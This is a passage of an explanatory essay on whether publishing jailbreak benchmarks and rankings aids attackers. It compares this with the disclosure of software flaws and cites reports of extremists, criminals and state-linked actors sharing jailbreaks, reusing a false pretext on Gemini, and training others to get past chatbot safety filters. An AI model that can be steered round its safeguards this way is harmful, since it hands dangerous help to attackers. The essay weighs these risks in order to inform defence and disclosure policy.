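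FAR.AI is more open than MLCommons about individual models, since it publishes each one's weaknesses by domain. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers whom one model refuses could "shop around" for another, and a public ranking helps them choose. One defence of publishing is that attackers who already have the toolkit could find these weaknesses themselves for $58, though the ranking still helps people without it.

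The better argument for publishing results is that it puts pressure on companies to improve, and Gleave's experience suggests that some need it. When FAR.AI privately reported serious jailbreaks, one developer made them its top priority, while another replied that fixing them was "not on our roadmap". The leaderboard is too recent for us to tell whether publicity changes the second kind of response.

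### Where the comparison with software fails

People who favour publishing attacks often point to the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why such disclosure tends to help defenders. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

Publishing software flaws still helps some attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who race to exploit newly patched flaws before everyone has installed the fix. One also looked for information about intended victims in reports submitted to bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who experimented with an archive of more than 85,000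 old vulnerability reports to make an AI model better at finding flaws. The hacking group APT45 sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test published exploits. Disclosure works for software because fixes usually outpace this kind of activity.

Hosted models have one advantage over ordinary software. The company changes them on its own servers, so customers don't have to install anything and attackers get no patch to study.

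But the fix is rarely complete, because it may miss reworded prompts, and a filter broad enough to catch them all will also block harmless requests, a tradeoff that software patches seldom involve. Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model.

A jailbreak can also affect several companies at once. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every domain. An evaluator who warns both companies must then choose between publishing after the first fix, which exposes the other company's users, and waiting for the second, which leaves the first fix unannounced in the meantime.

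The companies may not agree on how urgent a jailbreak is. Software security has a standard scale for the severity of a flaw, but Anthropic points out that jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent, and it has proposed a framework as a starting point. Without an agreed scale, it is hard to set a deadline that every developer will accept.

The comparison is weakest for open-weight models, since people who want harmful help have a reason to keep the old version.

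### Whether attackers have used published tests

Attackers share jailbreaks with one another. In June 2026, a user of a dark-web forum posted what was described as a complete jailbreak file for Claude Fable 5, according to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026). The user claimed to have got past restrictions on computer security topics within a day of the model's release. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model five weeks later, but this does not disprove the claim, because the forum's attack may have been of a different kind or Anthropic may have blocked it by then.

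Extremists also share methods with each other, according to researchers cited by DW who saw them exchanging prompts and links to chatbot conversations in messaging channels. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes a Cambridge study based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. ISIS has reportedly offered jailbreak training since 2023 and taught Boko Haram commanders to get past safety filters. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Antonia Juelich, who wrote the study, calls for tests against trained groups that share methods and switch accounts.

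Other attackers work out a method themselves, without needing a benchmark or a forum. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that a China-linked attacker found a false pretext that got Gemini to help, then reused it for other requests.

Investigators did not trace the attack to a published safety benchmark in any of these cases. The closest parallel is PentAGI, a public program that automates hacking. Anthropic says that such programs reproduce much of the method it documented in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in November 2025. By September 2026, every class of attacker it investigated was using that method. PentAGI is a ready-made tool, so this is evidence about the risk of publishing tools rather than test prompts. Anthropic does not say whether its own description of the campaign helped the method spread.

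The lack of a known attack that used a published benchmark is only weak evidence that benchmarks are harmless. A company can see the prompt an attacker sends but not where the attacker found it, and if the attacker reworded a published prompt, the source may be unrecognisable. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no company sees the prompt.

Companies that host models could look for better evidence in their own records. JailbreakBench's attack prompts have been public since 2024. A company could search for exact and close copies in the logs of accounts it has closed for misuse, and compare how often they appeared before and after the release. It would have to exclude researchers running the benchmark, who send the same prompts. The search would miss attackers who borrowed only the mechanism behind a prompt, but it would give a minimum figure for how often attackers use the published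 prompts.
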